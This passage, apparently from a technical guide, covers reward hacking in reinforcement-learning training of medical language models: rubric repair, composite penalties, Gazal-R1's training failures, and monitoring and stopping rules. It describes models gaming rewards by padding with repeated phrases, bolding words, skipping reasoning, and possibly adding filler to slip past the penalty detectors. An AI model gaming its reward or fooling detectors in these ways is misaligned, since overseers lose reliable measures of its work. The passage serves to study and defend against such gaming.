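2. The judge confirms that it passes, and another model confirms that the defect is real and serious.
3. A repair model rewrites the rubric. The change stands only if the bad response now fails and a reviewing model finds that the valid criteria have survived.

The cycle repeats up to seven times and ends early after three rounds without an accepted change. In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the capital, so the response earned full marks until the repair.

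Across nine sets of paired responses, the repaired rubrics gave the better response the higher score 77.09% of the time, compared with 70.11% for rubrics from a single prompt and 73.97% for the best competing method. Accuracy dropped to 71.69% when the model only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad response. On one test, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

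Policies trained with the repaired rubrics also did better on 13 of 15 measures, across three models and three benchmarks. The evidence that these rubrics reduce gaming is indirect. The policies kept their lead when the benchmarks corrected for length and style, but the experiments didn't track scores from both a training judge and a reference judge during a run. None of the benchmarks was specifically medical. Language models write the attacks and confirm the defects, so the rubric won't cover a clinical error that they all overlook.

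### Penalties for known tricks

If developers already know how a policy cheats, they can subtract points for it. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, targeted two habits in models that answer multiple-choice medical questions. One is stating the answer in the reasoning section without any reasoning, and the other is writing the reasoning outside that section. Their reward is

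R = correctness − 0.5 × early answer − 0.3 × outside text

Correctness is 1 for a right answer in the required format, 0 for a wrong one, and −1 for a wrong answer that also breaks the format. The early-answer term measures how closely the reasoning section resembles phrases such as "the correct answer is", and counts only when the similarity is above a threshold. The outside-text term is a fixed penalty for too many words before the reasoning starts.

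They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 questions, then tested them on 200 questions from the same exam collection and 200 from another source:

| Model and test | Violations without penalties | Violations with penalties | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, same exam | 23% | 5% | 34% | 40% |
| Qwen, other questions | 45% | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Llama, same exam | 11% | 6% | 41% | 42% |
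| Llama, other questions | 32% | 36% | 20% | 15% |

The penalties clearly helped Qwen. Before any training, Llama broke the rules in only 3% of its answers to the exam questions, so on those questions the penalties undid part of a problem that training had created. On the other questions, they didn't help Llama at all.

The same detectors are used to assign penalties and measure the violation rate, so a policy that learned to evade them would also appear to have stopped cheating. For example, adding a few sentences of filler before the answer might make the reasoning section less similar to the phrase "the correct answer is". Fifteen people compared the penalized Llama's answers with the original model's and preferred the penalized ones, but this doesn't separate the effect of the penalties from that of the rest of the training.

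### Gazal-R1's account of its own failures

Gazal-R1, a 32-billion-parameter medical model from TachyHealth, produced filler of this kind during training. *Gazal-R1* (Adly, Samy and Fawzy, 2025) describes several attempts to control the length of the model's answers to multiple-choice questions.

They began by penalizing long responses. The average length fell from 1,428 tokens to 245 before recovering to 465, and some of the short answers were badly written or seemed to contain invented facts. The length reward alone would have shown steady improvement early in the run.

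Their next reward favored short responses when the answer was right and long ones when it was wrong, to encourage more thought on hard questions. The model started lengthening its responses by repeating phrases. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably made this worse, since only length changes the reward within a group of wrong but correctly formatted answers. The team added a penalty for repeated three-word sequences.

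Around step 526, the model began to put nearly every word in bold, add meaningless phrases and contradict itself. The disturbance was visible in both the repetition penalty and the training loss. It started about 57 steps after the model finished its first pass through the training questions, which may be a coincidence. The model recovered as training continued.

Adly and colleagues also report right answers that followed from faulty reasoning, which a reward for the chosen letter can't detect. They blame reward hacking for a drop from 72.3% to 71.9% on MedMCQA, a test of mostly factual medical questions. That explanation is weak because it relies on human preferences for long answers, which weren't part of the reward, and because the drop is small enough to be chance.

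### What to log and when to stop

Most of these failures would be invisible in a plot of the total reward. Developers should record each reward term separately, along with the average length, the share of responses that keep the format, and the share of groups without a signal, split into all-pass and all-fail. They should also run the reference judge every 20 to 25 steps. These are the patterns to look for:

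| Pattern | Likely meaning | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training judge's score rises, reference score falls | The policy is exploiting the judge | Go back to the best checkpoint and read the criteria that only the training judge accepts |
| Both scores rise, but readers without the rubric prefer older answers | The rubric is missing something | Repair the rubric; a stronger judge won't help |
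| Reference score suddenly jumps | A real advance, or a trick that fools both judges | Read the answers before continuing |
| Length rises, correctness stays flat | Padding | Reward length or detail only in correct answers |
| Length collapses | The length penalty is too strong | Weaken it or apply it only to correct answers |
| Format rate rises, correctness stays flat | The policy has learned only the layout | Check whether the questions are too hard |
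| More all-fail groups | Questions are too hard, or the format check is too strict | Read the failures, then change the questions or the parser |
| More all-pass groups | The questions have become easy, or the judge accepts anything | Have the reference judge grade a sample |
| Responses become alike, with the same headings, or all reach the length limit | Late-stage gaming of general criteria | Stop and go back |

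The last pattern comes from Yang and colleagues' science run without dropout, where every late response reached the length limit. The policy's entropy, which is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to one choice for each next word, averaged 0.295 in that run and 0.347 with dropout. These signs help confirm gaming, but they appear after the gold score has peaked.

Besides tracking the numbers, someone should read perhaps 20 of the highest-scoring responses at each check, since a trick that raises the reward will be most common there, and compare them with responses from the start of the run. In medicine, this reader should be a clinician. At some checks, the clinician should also compare early and current responses without seeing the rubric.

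A reasonable rule is to stop training when the reference score has stayed below its peak for three checks in a row while the training judge's score keeps rising. One low reference score isn't enough, because the average over 300 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points if scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 25 points. In the 8-billion-parameter medical run, this rule would have ended training at around step 300 instead of step 600. A brief disturbance like Gazal-R1's is a reason to pause and read the responses, because the model may recover. Text written to mislead the judge is a reason to stop at once, whatever the scores are.

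After stopping, developers should correct the reward and resume from the checkpoint with the best reference score. The latest checkpoint has already learned how to game the old reward, and if the same behavior still occasionally raises the new reward, the policy won't have to discover it again.
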